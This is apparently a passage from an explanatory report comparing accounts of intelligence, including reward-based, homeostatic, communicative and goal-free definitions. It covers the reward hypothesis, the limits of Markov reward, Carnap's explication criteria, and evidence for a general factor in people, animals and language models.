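Friston's account is the easiest to translate into rewards. The animal that left the dark room to look for food chose as if it had a reward function in which being fed was worth log 0.95 = −0.05 and hunger log 0.05 = −3.00. Friston can fairly answer that his score for a plan also includes information gain, which a reward for food doesn't cover. Suppose one patch of berries always feeds the animal. Another has a 95 per cent chance of being good, but the animal can find out only by eating there, and it will go hungry if the patch is bad. Lower scores are better. The certain patch scores 0.05, and the uncertain one scores 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00 = 0.20, minus an information gain of 0.20, which makes 0. The animal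 therefore risks hunger to find out. If rewards depended only on being fed or hungry, and food was worth more, the animal would always choose the certain patch. To get the same choice as Friston's account, a designer would have to reward learning as well.

Whether all these accounts contain goals depends on what "goal" means. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that reinforcement learning researchers use the word in two ways, for getting as much reward as possible and for a concrete accomplishment such as grasping a spoon. The homeostat has no goal in the second sense. Someone could still argue that it has one in the first, wider sense, in which a system has a goal if we can describe it as maximising some reward.

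### The reward hypothesis

In his reward hypothesis, Sutton proposed that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) observe in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if this is true, and McCarthy was right to define intelligence by the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

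For any behaviour, there is some reward function that fits it, so the hypothesis is interesting only if it requires more than that. Bowling and colleagues treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between gambles on histories. They require the reward function to rank all of these as the goal does, including histories that never happen. They prove that such a function exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

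- **Completeness.** Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good. Someone who simply can't compare justice with mercy breaks this condition.
- **Transitivity.** If an apple is better than a banana and a banana is better than chocolate, the apple is better than the chocolate.
- **Independence.** Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two options doesn't change which is better. It follows that a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is no better than either. A parent with one sweet and two children may disagree, and prefer the toss to giving the sweet to either child outright.
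- **Continuity.** If one outcome is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. A taxi firm that refuses any extra risk of a crash, however small, to save its passengers time breaks this condition.
- **Temporal indifference.** Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their values by a fixed factor, which depends only on that step.

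When the preferences meet all five, the value u of a history obeys

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h).

Here t is one step (an observation and an action), h is the history that follows it, r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that says how much the rest counts. If the same step t comes before two histories A and B, its reward cancels:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

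So an earlier step can weaken or cancel a preference between A and B, but it can't reverse it.

People's goals don't obviously meet these conditions. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to Silver and colleagues' reliance on a single number for similar reasons. A defender of the single number can reply that people do choose between a walk and breakfast when they have to. But if someone who can't compare the two picks the walk today and breakfast tomorrow, her choices may not reflect an existing ranking.

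### Two rooms and four routes

Reinforcement learning nearly always uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the present situation and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be specified with any such reward. One of its examples has just two situations and two actions.

Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. Its designer wants it to turn left once and right once, in either order. In the first room, turning left earns a reward of *a* and turning right earns *b*. In the second, turning left earns *c* and turning right earns *d*.

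| First room | Second room | Total reward | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Right | a + d | Yes |
| Right | Left | b + c | Yes |
| Left | Left | a + c | No |
| Right | Right | b + d | No |

If "left, right" and "right, left" are both optimal, then both turns are optimal in each room, so "left, left" and "right, right" are optimal too. No choice of rewards avoids this. The totals for the two wanted routes add up to a + b + c + d, as do those for the two unwanted routes, so the wanted routes can't both have higher totals than the unwanted ones.

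The designer could rule out "right, right" and accept the other three routes by giving 1 for every left turn and 0 for every right turn. The four totals are then 1, 1, 2 and 0, and the designer can accept any route that earns at least 1. But the reward can't convey "different from last time". In Bowling and colleagues' terms, that task breaks temporal indifference, which doesn't allow an earlier step to reverse a later preference. Here the better turn in the second room is whichever one wasn't taken in the first.

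In a summary for general readers, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) give a more natural example. A robot has to go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going, and its position doesn't show that. Such tasks aren't rare curiosities. When Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small artificial environments, some of the sets were impossible to express in nearly every condition they tried. The theorem is still only about some combinations of task and environment. (In their survey, Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate it for every environment, which is too strong. If only one policy is possible, any reward will do.)

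### Giving the robot a memory

The usual reply is that the description of the robot's situation left out too much. If the robot remembers its first turn, the second room becomes two situations, "second room after a left turn" and "second room after a right turn". The designer can then give a reward of 1 for turning right in one and left in the other, and 0 for everything else, so that only the wanted routes earn a reward. *Rewarding Behaviors* presents an algorithm that automates this kind of conversion for many rewards that depend on the past.

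This reply is correct, and it removes the limit that Abel and colleagues found. If the reward may depend on the whole history, preferences that meet the other four conditions always fit some reward, because the reward for each step can be the change in value that the step brings. However, tracking the whole history can require a lot of memory. The robot needs to remember only one turn, but after twenty turns there are 2^20, or about a million, possible pasts, and a reward that treated them all differently would be very hard to learn from.

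Describing outcomes in more detail can make other goals fit the reward hypothesis too. The parent's preference for tossing a coin fits if "this child got the sweet by a fair toss" counts as a different outcome from "this child got the sweet because I chose her". But if a defender may redescribe the outcomes whenever a goal doesn't fit, the hypothesis becomes harder to refute and less informative, amounting to little more than the claim that a goal ranks outcomes consistently.

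For the same reason, translating a rival account into rewards doesn't show that the account was about rewards all along. Abel and Ho distinguish the form of a goal from its meaning. "Eat out less" and "cook at home more" ask for much the same behaviour, but the second is easier to plan with, because it is easier to think of a dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. The translation also runs in both directions. Given any list of rewards r(o) for a limited number of observations, one can define preferred probabilities in Friston's sense by

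p_C(o) = e^r(o) ÷ (the sum of e^r over all the observations),

and, leaving information gain aside, these will rank plans in the same order. If the first translation proves that Friston's animals secretly maximise reward, the second proves that reward maximisers secretly seek their preferred observations. Neither conclusion follows.

### Stopping and carrying on

A reward function can describe a regulator, which keeps a quantity within limits, as well as a maximiser, which makes it as large as possible. The difference between the two therefore does not clearly separate the equilibrium account from the goal-based one. According to *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), if the reward is the amount by which an action reduces a need, getting the most reward is equivalent to staying as close as possible to the body's set points.

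Suppose a bird needs 6 units of food, and its drive to eat is the square of the difference between what it needs and what it has eaten. The drive starts at 36. The first unit reduces it to 25, for a reward of 11, and the next five bring rewards of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. A seventh unit would raise the drive from 0 to 1, for a reward of −1, so the bird stops after six with a total reward of 36.

No strategy could have earned it more. If D_0 is the drive at the start and D_T the drive at the end, the rewards add up to

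(D_0 − D_1) + (D_1 − D_2) + … + (D_(T−1) − D_T) = D_0 − D_T.

Everything in between cancels, and since a drive can't be negative, the total can't exceed D_0. Growing hungry again doesn't help, because the bird loses as much reward by becoming hungry as it later gains by eating. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) proves that the limit also holds when later rewards count for less. A bird that earned 1 for every unit it ate, needed or not, would have no such limit. At a unit a minute, it would earn 60 an hour for as long as it kept eating.

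An experimenter could tell the two birds apart by leaving them with unlimited food, because one would stop taking it and the other wouldn't. The reward hypothesis doesn't distinguish between them, since both maximise a reward. People seem to behave in both ways. They drink until they are no longer thirsty, but many go on earning money long after they have enough to live on.

But capping a reward doesn't turn a maximiser into a homeostat. Legg and Hutter cap the total reward in every environment at 1, and their best agent still takes every chance to improve its prospects. If it controlled Ashby's magnets and had a 99 per cent chance of keeping them within their limits, it would look for a way to reach 99.9. Ashby's machine does nothing while the magnets are within their limits, even if the next position of the switch would be much safer. This suggests a sharper test than unlimited food, which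 is to offer the system a safer arrangement while it is doing well enough and see whether it takes it. Herbert Simon called settling for a good enough option "satisficing", and Abel and Ho list it among the kinds of goal that can express things a Markov reward can't.

A machine can also combine the two. In the *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), internal variables such as energy and temperature record the machine's condition rather than its success at a task, and a weight sets how much each matters. The number of deliveries a robot gives up as its battery runs down would be evidence of that weight.

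### Changing the partner

The communicative account locates intelligence in the exchange between people, so what a person can do should change when she changes partners. That alone is compatible with the goal-based account, whose defenders treat the partner as part of the environment and expect results to vary between environments. Pairing each of several people with each of several partners would make the disagreement testable.

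Suppose two learners each study with two teachers, and an examiner marks their teachback out of ten. The marks could come out in either of these ways.

| | With Ana | With Carl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If ability belongs to the learners** | | | |
| Ben | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Dee | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| **If it belongs to the pairs** | | | |
| Ben | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Dee | 3 | 9 | 6 |

In the upper half, Ben scores four marks more than Dee with either teacher, and both learners score two marks more with Ana than with Carl. In the lower half, neither learner is better overall, and neither teacher is, but some pairs score three times as many marks as others. A score for Ben alone would be useful only in the first case.

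Real results would almost certainly fall between the two, and the size of each effect is an empirical question. Pask and Scott's experiment with matching and mismatching lessons suggests that the fit between teacher and learner can matter a great deal. But if ability belonged only to pairs, the general factor in individuals' test results would be surprising. Even if the results matched the lower half of the table, nobody would have to conclude that the pair is intelligent. A defender could say that Ben is intelligent when he is with Ana, though not with every partner.

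### Goals that come late

Legg and Hutter's expected reward requires a scoring rule that exists before the agent acts. Bowling and colleagues likewise suppose that a goal comes before the environment and ranks every history that might occur. If a goal forms during the action, as Weinbaum and Veitas think it often does, there is no scoring rule from which to calculate an expectation beforehand, and one can only use the finished goal to score the action afterwards.

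Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi's art students could have tested this. Before starting, each student would write down what would make his drawing good. Afterwards, he would choose between his drawing and one that fitted the note better. If he preferred his own, the goal he wrote down was not the one he ended up with. A defender could say that the student had a more general goal from the start, to make a drawing that pleased him. He probably did, but he couldn't have used that goal to rank the two drawings until he had seen them and found out which he liked.

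A student may also be bad at putting his aims into words. A researcher could instead infer a reward function from the student's choices in the first half hour and test how well it predicted his later choices. If it predicted them well, the goal was probably there early on. If the researcher had to keep revising it, either the goal was changing or the researcher had assumed the wrong kind of reward function. One failure wouldn't show which, but repeated failures with many kinds of reward function would count against a goal that was fixed at the start.

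Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want their field to make more room for such cases. They think researchers too often treat learning as a search for the solution to a task, after which the agent can stop, rather than as continual adaptation. They leave open how to measure progress when there is no best solution to compare it with.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Experiments can show whether something inside a system represents an end and guides the system's behavior, whether the system stops when it has enough, how much its success depends on a particular partner, and whether its early choices predict its later ones. For example, the homeostat does not look for the safest setting, and this is true under any definition of intelligence.

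Other disagreements would remain no matter what experiments showed. Two people could know exactly how the homeostat works and still differ over whether to call its limits a goal. They could also differ over whether to count a teacher as part of the learner's environment or to count teacher and learner as one system. Abel and colleagues make agency depend on an observer's choices, but they leave open whether intelligence requires agency. If it does, people who disagree about whether the homeostat has a goal will also disagree about whether it has any intelligence, even though they agree about everything it does.

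## Whether intelligence needs a single definition

Perhaps nobody has to decide whether Ashby's homeostat is intelligent if no experiment can settle the question. Some scientists and philosophers would leave intelligence undefined and study particular abilities instead. Others think that without a shared definition, nobody can fairly compare a person with a crow or a computer program.

### Using the word without defining it

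Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, discussed the question in *Intelligence*, a short section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). An imaginary critic keeps asking for a precise definition, and Minsky keeps declining. He says an author should use words as other people do, and that people usually mean "the ability to solve hard problems". The critic points out that coral animals build structures larger than the pyramids. Minsky answers that such animals solve nothing themselves, because they only follow procedures they have inherited. Then evolution must be intelligent, says the critic. Minsky disagrees, because people also use the word for speed and efficiency, and evolution is very slow. (Weinbaum and Veitas, who do call evolution intelligent, depart from ordinary usage here.)

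Minsky argues that "intelligence" is our name for whichever of the mind's problem-solving processes we don't yet understand. The word will therefore cover fewer processes as psychology advances, just as the unexplored parts of a continent shrink when explorers map them. He thinks researchers should explain the processes rather than the word.

Minsky's two remarks don't fit together well. If psychologists completely understood how a mathematician finds proofs, she would have no intelligence in the second sense, but she would solve hard problems as well as before. The first remark is also a short version of the goal-based account, so Minsky wasn't neutral even though he declined to define the word.

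The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, think people apply the word "intelligence" to a jumble of separate traits, such as toolmaking, planning and communication, that helped our ancestors survive. Anyone who noticed that a neighbour had found a new way to escape leopards could copy it, so people became alert to solutions they hadn't expected. On this view, we call behaviour intelligent when it surprises us and stop when we can predict it. Chess, for example, stopped counting as a sign of intelligence after computers mastered it.

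Desmond and Haslam give the example of a California ground squirrel that chews a shed rattlesnake skin and rubs it on its body to disguise its scent. The squirrel looks clever doing this and stupid when it freezes in front of a car, but both behaviors usually keep predators from noticing it. Desmond and Haslam conclude that intelligence is mainly a synonym for being like a human, and that people are fond of large brains partly out of vanity. They want researchers to study how each species or machine came to act as it does in its own surroundings, and ask what success might be for a pigeon or a horseshoe crab. That question raises the old difficulty of deciding what an animal's goal is.

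Surprise probably does more to explain when people notice intelligence than what they mean by it. Nobody is surprised when an experienced engineer finds the fault in a bridge design, but people still think it took intelligence. A word can reflect human interests and still mark a real difference. "Edible" usually means edible for humans, but whether a mushroom is edible doesn't depend on what anyone expects of it.

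### Too many abilities for one scale

Halina calls "intelligence" an umbrella term, useful for pointing researchers towards a subject but too general for detailed science. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, remembers where it has hidden thousands of seeds, but it is no better than related birds at remembering colours. Having more of an ability isn't always an advantage. A woman whom researchers call AJ can remember every day of her life going back decades, and she finds the constant memories exhausting. Children do better than adults at problems with an unfamiliar kind of solution, because adults prefer ideas that have worked before. For Halina, behaving intelligently means balancing such advantages and drawbacks, and the best balance depends on the surroundings.

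This doesn't by itself rule out a single scale. Legg and Hutter's measure would count AJ's memory only for what it helped her achieve. But the balance that scores best depends on how much weight each environment gets, and nutcrackers and schoolchildren live in different environments.

Halina recommends working out how brains and behaviour are related within one species before comparing it with others, and dividing broad abilities into parts that researchers can measure separately. She also recommends studying animals' errors as well as their successes, since there may be only one way to solve a problem but many ways to get it wrong. For example, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping his hoof, but his failures when the questioner didn't know the answer showed that he was watching for tiny movements to know when to stop. In Quanta Magazine's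 *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses such a horse as a warning about AI, and wants to adapt the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals.

The philosopher Tim Crane, interviewed in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold, September 2026), says "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". He argues that because people can think intelligently or unintelligently, intelligence isn't a hidden process behind their thinking that science might uncover. Someone who is bad at mathematics may have a sharp insight into other people, and whether to call her intelligent depends on the context. He thinks researchers should ask what human cognitive capacities are. He denies that people, animals and machines can be placed on a single scale, and concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence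 in Bostrom's sense.

An evaluative word can still depend on facts that scientists study. "Healthy" is evaluative, and no single scale ranks a diabetic against someone with a broken leg, but doctors know a great deal about what keeps people healthy. Crane's conclusion about superintelligence doesn't follow either. A machine that did better than every human at mathematics, managing people and everything else would be ahead on every scale, so nobody would have to combine the scales to rank it above humans. Claims about how fast intelligence grows are more vulnerable. As *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* points out, an exponential curve of intelligence makes sense only if there is a single ordering to put on its vertical axis. The axis would also need units, because an ordering alone can't show that intelligence has doubled.

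### Carnap's four criteria

Anyone who says that a program is more intelligent than a person is using a standard, whether or not they state it. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that this standard should be explicit and shared. Each company or researcher now uses a different measure, and journalists report programs' IQ scores as if they meant the same as a person's.

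Chen uses a method called explication, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) and Wang had already applied to intelligence. Explication replaces a vague everyday concept with a useful and more exact one. Because the everyday concept is vague, its replacement can only be more or less satisfactory, not simply right or wrong. Carnap gave four criteria for judging how satisfactory it is.

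- **Similarity.** The new concept should fit most cases in which people used the old one, though large differences are allowed. Whales were once fish in everyday speech, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept that excludes them.
- **Exactness.** Clear rules should govern the new concept's use and connect it to other scientific concepts.
- **Fruitfulness.** The concept should help scientists state general laws, as temperature does. Carnap mentions psychologists who defined a quantity by an exact test, found no laws that involved it and dropped it.
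- **Simplicity.** The concept should be as simple as the other three criteria permit. This one matters least.

When Carnap explicated "probability", he found that people used the word for two things, how strongly evidence supports a claim and how often something happens in the long run. A doctor who says that a patient probably has flu is using the first sense, and a casino owner working out the odds on a roulette wheel is using the second. Carnap thought no broader concept covered both, so explicating "intelligence" may also require more than one replacement.

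### Six definitions and a seventh

Chen applies the criteria to six definitions and requires the winner to have no serious weakness on any of them.

| Intelligence as | What Chen counts in its favour | Chen's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| What IQ tests measure | Psychologists have used it productively for decades | It leaves out infants, animals and anyone else who can't take the test |
| Solving complex problems | It is simple and matches how researchers test AI | "Complex" has no exact meaning |
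| Maximising reward | It is simple and has helped AI research | Nobody can compare a person's inner rewards with a machine's |
| Adapting to environments | Many experts accept a version of it | It includes bacteria and viruses |
| Learning efficiently | It is testable and encourages better designs | Children learn better than adults, but few people think intelligence declines from childhood |
| Predicting | It is simple and easy to test | It doesn't explain what people do with their predictions |

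Rising scores also support the objection to IQ tests. The average has risen by 5 to 25 points in a generation, but few people believe that their parents' generation was that much less intelligent. One objection to defining intelligence by problem solving is that a person inside a very strong, fast and precise robot could solve more problems than before without becoming more intelligent. McCarthy had avoided this difficulty by counting only the computational part of the ability to achieve goals as intelligence.

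Some other objections are weaker. Chen says that defining intelligence by reward favours greedy children, who eat one marshmallow now instead of waiting for more. This is true only if each moment is scored separately, and Legg and Hutter add up the rewards over time. Chen replies that a child who waits may have waited by luck, but luck has little effect on an average over many trials. Chen also says that Chollet assumes unlimited data, although Chollet's definition accounts for how much practice a system has had.

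Prediction does best of the six definitions, but it doesn't fully satisfy Chen. By this definition, two people who foresee rain are equally intelligent even if only one takes an umbrella. A weather-forecasting program would also count as intelligent. Chen therefore proposes a seventh definition, the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the prediction. The benefit has to come from acting on the prediction, so a lucky accident doesn't count.

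The word "benefit" resolves the problem with the umbrella example, but it reintroduces goals. Staying dry is a benefit to someone on her way to work but not to a child who wants to jump in puddles. Chen's definition is therefore close to the goal-based account, but it requires an intelligent system to achieve its goals through prediction.

### The four accounts compared

Neither Carnap nor Chen compared the goal-based, communicative, relational and equilibrium accounts. The comparison below is this report's own, and someone else could reasonably rate the accounts differently.

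| Account | Similarity | Exactness | Fruitfulness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-based | Good, although it can include a giant table of answers | High, apart from the choice of reference machine | High: it underlies many tests and much AI research | Short in words, long as a formula |
| Communicative (Pask's version) | Good for explaining things, poor for silent skill | Moderate: teachback is a procedure, but someone has to judge it | Moderate in teaching, low elsewhere | Low: most of its words have special meanings |
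| Relational | Poor if everything alive is intelligent | Low: it can't rank a lichen against a crow | Low so far: studies of groups still score success at tasks | High |
| Equilibrium | Mixed: it fits adapting well, but can include a pebble | High in Ashby and Friston, low in Piaget | Moderate: it has produced models, and some have passed tests | High in Ashby, low in Friston |

The relational account's low similarity to the ordinary concept of intelligence would matter less if the account were more fruitful. Gleiser counts bacteria as intelligent. Carnap would allow this change if it led to new laws, as it did when zoologists stopped classing whales as fish, but Gleiser hasn't yet offered any.

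The goal-based account rates highest overall, partly because the criteria suit it. Carnap thought that quantities are generally more fruitful than rankings or categories, and Legg and Hutter set out to produce a quantity. But nobody can compute it exactly, so most of the account's fruitfulness comes from narrower tests. A teacher who wants to know whether a pupil has understood circles would learn more from teachback than from a total of rewards. A concept can be fruitful for one purpose and useless for another, which is a reason for choosing a definition for each purpose.

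### A definition that specifies no goals

Choi's *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (April 2026) tries to measure intelligence without goals, rewards or chosen environments. It starts from John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. A questioner could ask him to multiply any two numbers. No finite book can list every answer, so the book must contain general rules.

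Choi turns this into a measure called intelligence density:

I(S) = log N(S) ÷ C(S).

- S is the system, such as a rulebook, a program or a brain.
- N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can give to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if having one doesn't help to describe the other more briefly.
- C(S) is the length in bits of a full description of the system, including its stored data.

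A system memorises if its description must grow with the number of its outputs, and knows a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of outputs grows without limit. For example, Choi allows about 70,000 bits for a multiplication table covering numbers of up to two digits, and about 800 bits for the rules of long multiplication with a small table.

| System | Description in bits | log₂ of the number of questions | Density |
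|---|---|---|---|
| Table, up to 2 digits | 70,000 | 13.3 | 0.0002 |
| Rules, up to 2 digits | 800 | 13.3 | 0.017 |
| Rules, up to 100 digits | 800 | 664 | 0.83 |
| Rules, up to 1,000 digits | 800 | 6,644 | 8.3 |

(Choi gives 0.00005 for the table, which doesn't match its own figures. Counting 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 as separate outputs, although both make 12, doesn't change the pattern.) The density of the rules increases as the numbers get larger, while larger tables do worse. Legg and Hutter's giant table of ready-made answers could therefore be intelligent by their definition but not by this one.

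The formula doesn't depend on whether the outputs are correct. Choi says that a system with wrong outputs may generalise powerfully but badly, and that this doesn't make it unintelligent. But a coin-tossing machine also satisfies the formula, because it is easy to describe and a thousand tosses can produce 2^1000 different sequences, most of them unrelated to one another. Choi accepts that a truly random source satisfies the formula and relies on correctness to exclude it.

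Judging whether an answer is correct still requires a standard. Choi points out that 1 + 1 = 0 is correct in some number systems, so someone has to specify the system before anyone can mark the answer. That standard is the test for success in Newell and Simon's idea of a problem. Choi also says that a system that knows a subject repeats a short rule, part of which signals "whether the goal has been reached".

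Choi can fairly reply that a standard isn't a goal of the system. A pocket calculator's answer can be correct or incorrect even though the calculator doesn't want anything. The definition therefore doesn't attribute a goal to the machine, but an observer must still choose the subject and its standard. Newell and Simon's account also requires no more than that choice.

Even with a standard of correctness, the measure has trouble with very easy tasks. A program that repeats whatever anyone types has an extremely short description and gives endlessly many independent outputs, all of them correct copies. Its density would exceed that of the multiplication rules, so the measure seriously fails to match the everyday concept of intelligence.

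### Whether abilities go together

A single score would describe someone well if being good at one mental task always meant being good at the others. People who are good at one task do tend to be good at others. Van der Maas and colleagues, whom Chen quotes, regard the positive correlations between all kinds of intelligence test as the core of intelligence research. In a varied set of tests, the general factor usually accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the differences between people.

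The pattern is much weaker in animals. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and three colleagues pooled 555 correlations between animals' results on different tasks and found an average of 0.185. At that level, success at one task would account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in another. Halina cites great-tailed grackles, where the birds that adapted most flexibly were no better or faster at solving problems. Unreliable tests may hide some of the relationship, since a frightened animal, or one that isn't hungry, may do badly. If chance produced half the variation in every test, a true correlation of 0.37 would show up as 0.185.

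Studies of AI models have found different numbers of factors underlying test performance. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported in 2024 that 591 language models' results on 12 tests had a strong general factor. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found that three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling, best explained the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. These models are now old, and they differed greatly in size and training, which can produce strong correlations by itself. Similarly, if toddlers and adults competed in the same sports day, the best runners would also be the best throwers, mainly because they were adults.

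Correlations between test scores don't prove that there is a general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that many small, unrelated abilities could produce them. Suppose there are 100 such abilities, all equally variable, and each test score is the sum of 50 chosen at random. Two tests will share about 25 abilities, so the correlation between their scores will be about 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5, even though no ability has to contribute to every test.

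If there is a general ability, the correlations don't show whether to define it as solving problems, predicting or learning efficiently, because someone who continues a number series may be doing all three. Weak correlations don't refute a definition either. Decathlon points rank the athletes whether or not good runners tend to be good throwers. Similarly, Legg and Hutter's measure would give every agent a score even if success in one environment were unrelated to success in another.

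The choice of definition matters less when abilities are closely correlated, because rival definitions will then put people or machines in much the same order, and a single score will predict a good deal about each of them. When the correlations are weak, a different definition can reverse the order, and a single score hides most of the differences. On present evidence, a single score is considerably more informative about a person than about a grackle.
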